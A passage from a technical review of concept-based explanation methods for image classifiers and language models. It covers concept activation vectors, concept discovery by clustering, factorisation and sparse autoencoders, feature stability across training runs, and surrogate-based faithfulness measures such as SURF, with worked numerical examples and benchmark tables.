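A unit that responds to both horses and pool tables could explain such a change, but only 7 of the 69 units exceeded the cutoff for both of their labels. The low cutoff probably contributes too. "Tent" barely exceeded it for unit 257, and a label that weak can be assigned just because no other concept in the dataset matches the unit better.

They also trained CAVs for 32 concepts on both ADE20k and Pascal. Given a random image with the concept and a random image without it, the vectors scored the image with the concept higher about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random vectors in the network's 512-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity within about 0.04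 of zero, so the two vectors for a concept were little more similar than random ones.

The datasets differ a great deal. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and bedrooms in Pascal often show a person or animal asleep on the bed. But some of the difference between the CAVs may have another cause. In 512 dimensions, many planes separate the same two sets of images almost equally well, so even CAVs from two halves of one dataset might not be very similar. Comparing two such CAVs would show how much of the difference is due to the datasets.

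Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To support this further, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce the network's original predictions on the probe images. Even with access to all the activations, the new layer matched 63.7% of the predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. They regard these figures as upper limits on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation based on each dataset can capture.

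The advice to use a probe dataset that resembles the training data has a drawback when the training data contain a shortcut. A probe dataset that resembles Waterbirds would show most of its water behind waterbirds, the same correlation that produced the false score of 1. The analyst needs images that resemble the training data but vary the concepts independently, and usually someone has to create them.

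### Are the concepts easier to learn than the classes?

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the fixtures first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues question this because the concepts often seem harder to recognise than the classes. They measured how well a linear classifier could detect each concept from a network's activations, using average precision adjusted for how rare the concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. On a bird dataset, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

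The comparison for bathrooms used the five most important concepts according to another method, which expresses predictions as sums of concept vectors. The class scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9%, "shower" 18.8%, "countertop" 12.6%, "bathtub" 11.1% and "screen door" 9.6%. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a concept must be easy to learn for an explanation based on it to be correct. (They also ran a study with 125 participants on whether people can recognise such concepts.)

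This requirement is too strict. A network can reach a reliable conclusion from several unreliable signs. For example, if five independent signs are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. The comparison also favours the classes, because the network learned them from a very large training set, whereas the concept classifiers were linear and sometimes had little more than ten positive examples. The low scores are still a good reason for doubt, since a vector that barely detects bathtubs is unlikely to represent bathtubs accurately.

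### Differences between runs, layers and positions

The CAV depends on the random images even when the set of concept images is fixed. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, under fairly mild conditions on the activations. Their experiments on image, tabular, text and combined image-text models showed the same pattern.

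By contrast, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew in most of the experiments. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to images with a derivative close to zero, where a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign. If the network doesn't use a concept at all, every image in the class has a derivative close to zero, as in the middle row of the bird table. An unstable score may therefore be a sign that the concept is irrelevant.

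They recommend using as many random images as possible in a single run to get a stable vector. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the images among several runs and averaging the results, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Neither method helps if the concept images are biased, since the theory treats those images as fixed. More random images would only make the CAV in the bird example vary less around (0.6, 0.8).

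The measured influence of a concept can also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues found a network in which the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class when measured in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAVs in both layers had accuracies above 93%. To measure how common this is, they used the score |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is higher than for random CAVs. The score is 1 if the influence has the same sign in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split.

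The average score was 0.84 for the generated pictures and 0.87 for photographs, so layers usually agree. But 23% of the combinations of concept and class for generated pictures, and 14% for photographs, scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority. An analyst who tests only one layer would miss this disagreement.

Nicolson and colleagues also prove that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly with an added function that repeats at regular steps along the first CAV. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so the "striped" CAVs from two different layers, strictly speaking, define different concepts.

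A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images, because in a convolutional layer it has a separate entry for each channel at each position. If the stripes are always on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left. This causes errors when the analyst doesn't notice it, but Nicolson and colleagues also used it to show that a network was sensitive to position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the score for "stripes on the left" was high, while the score for "stripes on the right" often did not differ from that of random CAVs.

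The meaning of a CAV also depends on the comparison images. In a classifier for melanoma, a type of skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for medical concepts such as irregular streaks were only 50% to 65% accurate when compared with random images. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they used comparison images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. CAVs for possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the picture, were 80% to 90% accurate. CAVs may therefore be better at testing for simple artefacts than for the subtle features a doctor would want to ask about.

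### Proposed repairs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that a linear classifier is the wrong tool for finding a concept's direction. It is trained to separate two sets of images, so it will use any activation that helps, including some that the concept doesn't affect.

Suppose a concept adds 1 to h₁ and nothing to h₂, while brightness, which varies from image to image, shifts both by the same amount. A linear classifier for the concept can cancel out brightness by using h₁ − h₂, so its unit normal is about (0.7, −0.7). If the class logit equals h₂, its derivative along that normal is about −0.7 for every image, and the TCAV score is 0. The concept therefore appears to lower the logit, although it has no effect on h₂.

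Their solution, the pattern-based CAV, is the difference between the average activations of images with and without the concept. In this example it is (1, 0), which gives the correct derivative of zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the same calculation for getting stable vectors and cite a measurement showing that it is on average about 46 times faster than training classifiers.

Pahde and colleagues tested it on generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a particular wing. All other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. With pattern-based CAVs, the scores showed the strongest possible dependence in all three networks, whereas classifier-based CAVs fell short in two of them. But they measured how far the score was from 0.5, so a score of 0, which would mean that the defining part counts against its own class, would have been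 as good a result as 1. The test also didn't cover concepts that the networks ignore.

Pattern-based CAVs do not solve the problem in the bird example. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), the same direction that the classifier found. This difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of images, and the water pictures contain more waterbirds. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. They also note that classifier-based CAVs may still be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

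*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses correlated concepts by making their vectors orthogonal (perpendicular) after training. One simple way is to subtract from one vector its component along the other. For example, if the "waterbird" vector (1, 0) is accurate and the uncorrected water vector is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the water vector's component along "waterbird" and rescaling gives (0, 1), the correct vector for water.

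Simply making concept vectors perpendicular can overcorrect. An analyst who learns the "waterbird" vector from similarly correlated pictures might get (0.8, 0.6). Making the "water" vector perpendicular to that gives (−0.6, 0.8), which changes the TCAV score from 1 to 0, and both scores are wrong. Some concepts, such as blue and sky, are also actually related, and making their vectors perpendicular would misrepresent how the network encodes them.

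Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking CAVs rather than correcting them. They suggest training CAVs in several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts, and plotting which positions in the image contribute most. In the bird example, the similarity of 0.6 between the "water" vector and an accurate "waterbird" vector would have been a warning. But both this comparison and orthogonalisation require the analyst to suspect that birds are the problem and to have labelled pictures of them.

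## How are concepts discovered without human labels?

A CAV can only test a concept that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Wexler and co-authors analysed an image classifier without choosing any concepts beforehand. For the class "basketball", the most important concept they found was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they then checked.

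The usual procedure for discovering concepts has five steps:

1. Choose some images, often of a single class, and divide them into patches.
2. Run the patches through the network and record their activations in one layer.
3. Cluster the activations or split them into components. Each cluster or component is a candidate concept.
4. Score the importance of each concept for the class.
5. Display the patches that show each concept most strongly, so that a person can name it.

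*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, divides the methods for step 3 into clustering and matrix factorisation. Mathematically, clustering is a special case of factorisation. Let A be a table of activations with one row per patch and one column per unit. All the methods below look for two smaller tables, U and W, such that

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U contains the amount of every concept in one patch. The methods differ mainly in the constraints they place on U and W.

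### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani and co-authors called their method ACE (automatic concept-based explanations). They took 50 images of a class and cut each one separately into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture textures, parts and whole objects. They enlarged each segment to the size of a full image and recorded its activations in a late layer. They then grouped the segments by their activations using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k cluster centres, and removed segments that were unlike the rest of their cluster. Finally, they used the TCAV score of each remaining cluster to measure its importance.

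In k-means, each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a segment that shows both a wing and water must count as one or the other. Removing outliers makes the clusters easier to understand but also removes anything that appears in only a few images. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a single police van picture that contains grass, and they consider the grass unrelated to the class. But rare cases can be the ones an analyst needs, such as the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set.

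### Non-negative factorisation

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced the clusters with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). (This Zhang is not the head of the Shanghai group.) The method, ICE, treats every position in the network's last feature map as a patch. NMF minimises the squared difference between A and UWᵀ and allows no negative numbers in U or W, so concepts can add to each other but not cancel.

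Suppose that a layer has three units and that four patches produce these invented activations:

| Patch | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gull's wing | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Open water | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Gull on a lake | (2, 3, 6) | 1 | 2 |
| Wing above waves | (6, 4, 3) | 3 | 1 |

Concept 1 has the direction (2, 1, 0) and concept 2 has the direction (0, 1, 3). For the gull on a lake, 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 6), as required. A person looking at the patches would probably name the concepts "feathers" and "water".

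ICE usually works at the last layer before the logits, where each class has a fixed weight for every unit. If the weights for "waterbird" are (1, 0, 0.5), one unit of "feathers" adds 2 to the logit and one unit of "water" adds 1.5. For the gull on a lake, feathers add 2 to the logit and water adds 3, which would reveal the shortcut.

The result depends on which patches the analyst collects. For these four, no other pair of non-negative directions gives an exact match, apart from rescaling or reordering the same two. But if the analyst had only the last two patches, the directions (2, 3, 6) and (6, 4, 3) would also match exactly. Each concept would then be a mixture of bird and water, and the shortcut would be much harder to recognise.

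In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) also use NMF and acknowledge that the factorisation is generally not unique. They apply it to random crops of images, which they enlarge without filling in any background. They select images by the class the model predicts, even when the prediction is wrong, because they want to explain the model, not the labels. In one example, a classifier mistook an astronaut on the moon for a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

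CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with the total Sobol index. The analyst multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and runs the rest of the network on the altered activations. A concept's index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were held fixed. It therefore includes the concept's interactions with other concepts.

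The index can detect a concept that the TCAV score misses because the concept's effect has levelled off. In the earlier example, where the logit is min(h₂, 1) and h₂ = 3, multiplying h₂ by a random number between 0 and 1 lowers the logit in a third of cases, so the index is positive.

### Subspaces instead of directions

A single direction may be too narrow to represent some concepts. For example, wheels seen from the front and from the side might produce different activations that all lie in one plane. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore defines a concept as a linear subspace, the set of all weighted sums of a few directions.

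The method finds the subspaces by clustering activation vectors. It expresses each vector as a weighted sum of as few others as possible, then groups vectors that help to express one another. The main directions of variation within a cluster span its concept's subspace. A leftover subspace contains everything perpendicular to all the concept subspaces.

At the last hidden layer, this splits each logit exactly into one contribution per concept, a contribution from the leftover and a constant. Like universal matching, the exact sum is no evidence that the concepts are good, because it would also hold for random subspaces. Vielhaben and colleagues state the condition that no two subspaces overlap, but the split needs a stricter one. Three different lines in a plane meet their condition, yet there are many ways to divide a vector in the plane among them.

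Vielhaben and colleagues measure completeness as the share of a class's weight vector w that the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

where w⊥ is the part of w in the leftover subspace. Suppose w = (3, 4) and the only concept lies along the first axis. Then η is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. For an image with activations (5, 1), however, the concept contributes 15 of the 19 points in the logit, and for one with (1, 5) it contributes only 3 of 23. Since η depends on the weights alone, it doesn't show how much of a given prediction the concepts account for.

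Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept the subspaces but went back to image segments, which they expected people to recognise more easily. Their method, HU-MCD, uses the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects, to get the segments. They pass each segment's mask through the classifier along with the image to avoid filling the surroundings with an artificial colour. For the class "tailed frog", they discovered a concept of human hands, which is probably a shortcut.

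The segmentation model learned from outlines that people annotated, so HU-MCD still relies partly on human labels. It also discards segments that cover less than 1% of the image, so a small shortcut, such as the metal token on the hospital scans, might never become a candidate concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, researchers widely use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn far more directions than the layer has dimensions. They do so because single units often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small separate network trained on the activations of the model under study. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two halves as follows, with a for the activation vector of one token:

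z = σ(W_enc · a + b_enc)

â = W_dec · z + b_dec

The encoder turns a into a long list z of feature activations, and σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder then reconstructs a from them. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, which is the SAE's version of a concept. In the standard type, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + α · Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A newer type, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and instead keeps only the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 features and k = 64, so at most 0.4% of the features were active for any token.

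The penalty influences what counts as a feature. Suppose one direction, (1, 0), stands for "green" and another, (0, 1), for "hand". Reconstructing (1, 1) from these two requires activations that add up to 2. A third direction, (0.71, 0.71), could reconstruct it alone with an activation of 1.41. Training therefore favours a separate feature for "green hand" if there is room for one. This feature resembles an AND interaction, but it depends on how often activations occur together, not on the model's output.

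### The completeness score

K-means, NMF and SAEs all choose concepts that reproduce the activations well, whether or not those concepts affect the output. Yeh, Kim and co-authors use the prediction itself in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They first compute how closely each part of an input matches each concept. A small new network turns these scores back into activations, and the remaining layers of the original network turn those into a prediction. The completeness score is

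(accuracy from the concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the model − chance accuracy)

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time and predictions from the concept scores alone are right 70% of the time, completeness is (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means predictions from them are as accurate as the model's.

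Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts, and call the result ConceptSHAP. Suppose the concept "feathers" alone gives 50% accuracy, or a completeness of 0.5, and "water" alone gives 58%, or 0.6. Together they give a completeness of 0.75. Feathers contribute 0.5 if added first and 0.15 if added second, so their average contribution is 0.325. Water's average is 0.425, and the two averages add up to 0.75.

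Completeness can also jump when a single concept is added. For example, if the answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, a prediction from all but one of them is no better than guessing, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept raises it to 1.

Yeh and colleagues can also train the concept directions to maximise completeness. To keep the concepts understandable, they reward directions that lie close to their nearest patches and penalise directions that resemble one another. When people have labelled the concepts, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* suggests using a low completeness score as a sign that more labels are needed.

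The formula is flawed as a measure of explanation because it compares predictions with the correct labels instead of the model's own predictions. For example, a classifier might decide by background alone and be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images. If its activations also contain enough information to identify every bird, bird features could give 100% accuracy. Their completeness would then be (1 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5), or 1.11, although the classifier ignores them. Comparing with the classifier's own decisions would still give (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9, because those decisions match the correct labels on 95% of the images.

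A completeness score is also an average over a dataset. With a score of 0.75, the concepts could be slightly inadequate for every class, or excellent for most classes and useless for a few. Harsanyi interactions account exactly for the network's output on one input, but the analyst has to compute a new list for each input. Their sum is exact for any network, whereas a completeness score can be low, so a high score gives some information about the concepts, though it doesn't ensure fidelity.

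### Choices that remain with the analyst

The number of concepts is largely a matter of judgement. Grobrügge and colleagues criticise the 10 concepts in ICE and the 25 in ACE and CRAFT as arbitrary. They use the average number of segments per image, which is reproducible but has no obvious connection to the number of concepts in the network. Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until η reaches 0.5, so they choose a target for η instead of a number of concepts.

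The choice of layer also affects which concepts the analyst finds. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and chose a late one, "mixed_8", because earlier layers are better at comparing colours and textures and later ones at comparing objects. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that runs ACE, uses an earlier layer, "mixed4c", by default. Users can change both the layer and the number of clusters, so two people could run ACE on the same classifier and get different concepts.

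CRAFT reduces the dependence on one layer by splitting concepts that are hard to understand into sub-concepts. It takes the 10% of crops in which such a concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. This produces a hierarchy of concepts, but a person still decides which ones need splitting.

People also choose the names of the discovered concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people the same set of segments, 19 called it "human" or "person" and 8 called it "face" or "head". Calling the concept "person" rather than "face" leads to a different prediction about whether it is present in a picture of someone from behind. For SAE features, researchers often have a language model describe a feature based on texts that activate it, then test whether the description predicts activation in other texts. A good result shows that the description fits the feature, but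 not that the model depends on the feature.

### Do repeated runs find the same features?

Training an SAE starts from random values, set by a number called the seed. If an SAE recovers the features a model uses, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both received the same data in the same order.

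The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair features across SAEs one to one so that their total similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and the cosine similarity in each was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. Both figures are far above chance, since random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7, but they are low for a method meant to find a model's true features. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in the other eight.

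Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activation well. The closest feature in the other SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete or universal list of features.

Their own experiments limit this conclusion somewhat. Standard SAEs with the penalty on activations were more stable than TopK SAEs, and longer training increased the overlap. Adding features to the dictionary reduced it, which is a problem because researchers use large dictionaries to find more specific features.

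Gerasimov and colleagues replied in June 2026 with a larger study of 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because they used a different model, half as many features and only the decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

The unstable features were active less often, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. To allow for the lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, and this still harmed the reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones did. But a feature with a small average effect can be important in the few texts where it is active, and those may be the texts that matter in a safety audit.

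They propose that runs differ because several features can lie in the same plane. Many pairs of directions describe such a plane equally well, so each run may find a different pair. In a test with artificial data, they placed 80 features in general positions and 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If this explanation is right, the plane is a better candidate for a concept than any direction within it, much as in MCD.

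The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable features span a region with an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60% of that of the activation space. That is too large to be a single concept, and even two random regions of this size would overlap a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

Their most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. SAEs trained on its activations had few features that reappeared across runs, yet automatically written descriptions of their features could still score well. Stability across runs therefore distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one even when description scores are similar. Li and Zhang likewise found that interactions recur less often in networks trained on corrupted data.

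More data makes features more stable, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead of the seed and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. For two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a batch of tokens.

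| Training tokens | Standard SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The smaller runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the full one, so good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has found the same features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features converge as data increase, but their proof assumes the disputed claim that the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features.

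Failing to find a feature in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. One remedy is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, the reconstruction quality of these SAEs was almost the same as that of an ordinary SAE. But pooling can't correct a bias in the data, for example if nearly all the pictures of water contain waterbirds.

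## Can a concept explanation be faithful, complete and simple at once?

NMF and sparse autoencoders choose concepts that reproduce a layer's activations, so an analyst has to test separately whether the concepts also account for the network's output. Researchers have proposed many such tests, which don't all measure the same thing.

### What counts as fidelity

Five meanings are common:

- Matching the output on masked inputs. This is the standard for interactions. Zhang and colleagues keep the error within a small tolerance on all 2ⁿ masked versions of one input. A text of 100 words has far too many masked versions to try, so *ProxySPEX* (2025), a method for estimating interactions in longer inputs, tests each explanation on 1,000 of them.
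- A positive derivative. TCAV counts the images for which an infinitesimal step along the concept's direction raises the logit.
- A drop in performance after deletion. If removing a concept lowers the network's accuracy, the network presumably relied on it.
- Reconstruction by a surrogate, a simpler function that computes the model's output from the explanation alone.
- Agreement with a unit's activity. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that a label for a neuron should approximate the function from the input to that neuron's activation. This leaves out the network's output.

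*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* combines the derivative and deletion in one definition, which measures how much the output changes when the amount of a concept in the activations changes. The change to the concept can be tiny or can remove it completely. If the logit has levelled off, as in the earlier example, the same concept can fail the test when the change is tiny and pass when the concept is removed.

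The scores aren't comparable even when they agree. In the earlier example of a gull on a lake, feathers contribute 2 to the "waterbird" logit and water contributes 3. Suppose a second explanation assigns them contributions of 2.9 and 3. Both explanations rank water first, so a deletion test that removes the most important concept first gives them the same score. TCAV gives both concepts a score of 1. Only a surrogate that adds the contributions reveals the mistake, because its total is 5.9 instead of 5.

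The tests also cover different inputs. The R² of 0.997 for interactions is measured on masked versions of single inputs, whereas a deletion score usually averages over many images of a class. Comparing a deletion score of 0.9 with an R² of 0.997 therefore doesn't show which explanation is more faithful.

### The case against deletion tests

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, put the tests for discovered concepts into one framework. An explanation E(x) contains the amount of each concept in the input x and the importance of each concept for each class. A surrogate s computes the outputs from these numbers, and the error of the explanation is

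average over x of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

where f(x) is the network's output and d measures the difference. Deletion tests don't compute this error. They remove concepts in order of importance and treat a large loss of performance as a sign of fidelity. Nearly every discovery method came with its own version (CDISCO finds concept directions by singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a table):

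| Method | What the test removes | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | pixels, replaced with grey | class accuracy |
| MCD | pixels, filled in to match their surroundings | class accuracy |
| HU-MCD | pixels, masked so that the network largely ignores them | class accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | pixels, replaced with grey | number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | network weights, set to zero | class accuracy |
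| CRAFT | concept amounts, set to zero | class logit |

The idea comes from feature attribution, which scores pixels or words. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) treat concept importance as a general form of attribution, which lets them reuse attribution's evaluation metrics.

Kumar and Ahuja think the problems carry over as well. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting it to zero has to remove all of the concept and nothing else, but removing the flawed "water" vector in the earlier bird example also removed the bird. Second, deletion may produce activations unlike any that real images produce, just as masking can produce inputs unlike the training data. If both concepts in the gull example are zero, the activations are (0, 0, 0), and we may learn little about gulls from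 the network's response. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack that changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide the model's reliance on undesirable features.

These are good reasons for caution, but Kumar and Ahuja leave deletion tests out of their experiments, so they don't show how often such tests rank concept explanations wrongly. A control can also reduce the problem. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the most important concepts with removing the same number of randomly chosen ones that also support the prediction. Any harm from deletion in general should affect both.

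Deletion also has an advantage over a surrogate because it is an intervention. In the Waterbirds example, a surrogate that receives only bird features could reproduce most outputs of a classifier that uses only the background. Deleting the bird features would show that the classifier does not use them, if one could delete them cleanly. Researchers still use these tests. *ConEx* (October 2026), a concept method, measures concept faithfulness with deletion and insertion scores.

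The objections apply just as much to interactions, which consist entirely of differences between outputs on masked inputs.

### SURF, a surrogate that only adds

Kumar and Ahuja want a surrogate to be as simple as possible because it represents the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation is complicated, the reader still doesn't know how the network reached its output. They also want the surrogate to use every part of the explanation, including the importances, and to reproduce the outputs for all classes, not just the predicted one.

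Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds the results. For class i,

ŷᵢ = Σ over k of αᵢₖ · cᵢₖ

where cᵢₖ is the amount of concept k and αᵢₖ is its importance. SURF has no parameters to train. It reports two errors. SURF-MAE is the average absolute error of the logits over all classes. SURF-EMD compares the probabilities:

½ · Σ over i of |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, averaged over the images

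This is the share of probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

SURF works only at the network's last layer, where each class's logit is already a weighted sum of the activations. Using each class's weight vector as its one concept therefore explains the logits perfectly. In the gull example, the weights for "waterbird" are (1, 0, 0.5), a vector of length 1.12. The activations (2, 3, 6) have a component of 4.47 in that direction, and 1.12 × 4.47 = 5, the correct logit.

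### Random concepts should score worse

No one knows the true fidelity of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three whose order of fidelity is clear in advance. The first is the perfect explanation just described. The second keeps its directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third has random directions as well. They applied SURF and two earlier surrogate measures to a ResNet-50 image classifier with 101 classes. The table gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network favour the same class, averaged over ten runs.

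| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConceptSHAP's, trained to match probabilities | 9.02% | 9.02% | 97.6% |
| ConceptSHAP's, trained to match logits | 6.13% | 6.13% | 6.1% |
| ICE's | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concept amounts and passes them to the original last layer. It never uses the importances, so random importances would still get a perfect score. The measure is a reasonable test of the concepts, but it doesn't test the importance chart that a reader sees.

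ConceptSHAP's measure, which underlies the completeness score, also ignores the importances. It uses a small network trained to rebuild the activations. With about a million learned parameters, that network found the right class from random directions in 97.6% of cases, but its logits were off by 168 on average, so agreement on the top class isn't enough.

The 9.02% for a perfect explanation is probably a training failure. The small network could get every logit right by multiplying the concept amount by a fixed vector whose dot product with each class's weights equals the length of those weights. Such a vector normally exists with 101 classes and about 2,000 activations. The check also gave the small network one concept amount at a time, whereas ConceptSHAP normally supplies all the concept amounts together. Better training might raise the 9.02%, but it wouldn't fix the 97.6%, and a measure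 that depends this much on how well an extra network trains is hard to trust.

Of the three measures, only SURF ranks the explanations correctly. Its perfect score for the first explanation follows from its formula, so only its scores for the other two count as evidence. SURF-EMD rises from 0 for the first explanation to 0.862 for the one with random importances and 0.883 for the fully random one. Top-class agreement is almost useless for judging those two, because it is still 97.5% when the importances are random.

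That last step is small because SURF-EMD is close to its practical limit. If the network gives one class a probability of 89% and the surrogate spreads its probability evenly over 101 classes, the error is already about 0.88. A value near 0.88 can therefore mean that the explanation favours the wrong classes or favours the right ones far too weakly.

### The benchmark of discovery methods

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class:

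| Method | SURF-EMD | SURF-MAE | Same top class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder assigns almost a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. They do not set a threshold for "faithful". Whether an error of 0.195 matters depends on what the explanation is for.

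They attribute the poor results to most methods learning a class's concepts only from images of that class. To reproduce all 101 logits for a picture of a gull, SURF also has to measure how much of the "piano" concept the picture contains, which concepts learned from gull images did not have to capture. This requirement is fair if the reader wants to know why the network chose "gull" over "piano", but less relevant if they only want to know which parts of the picture support "gull".

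Some of the error may arise because CRAFT's importances are on a different scale. They are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. For the gull on the lake, with one unit of feathers and two of water, the indices are about 0.31 and 0.69. SURF treats them as weights and gets 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 2 = 1.69 instead of 5. The indices correctly rank water above feathers in influence on this image, but they are not meant to be weights in a sum. CRAFT's results fit this account, since its surrogate agrees with the network on the top class for 90.6% of images, while its SURF-EMD is as bad as that of a random explanation.

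By contrast, the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* explains that for MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set each concept's importance to the dot product of the class weights and the concept direction. This is the weight SURF needs. They left out the part of the activations that no concept covers, because a reader can't interpret it. Computing the same kind of importance for CRAFT and ICE would show how much of the gap is due to the concepts themselves. Kumar and Ahuja could still reply that readers naturally take importances as weights, and that an explanation is at fault if it misleads them.

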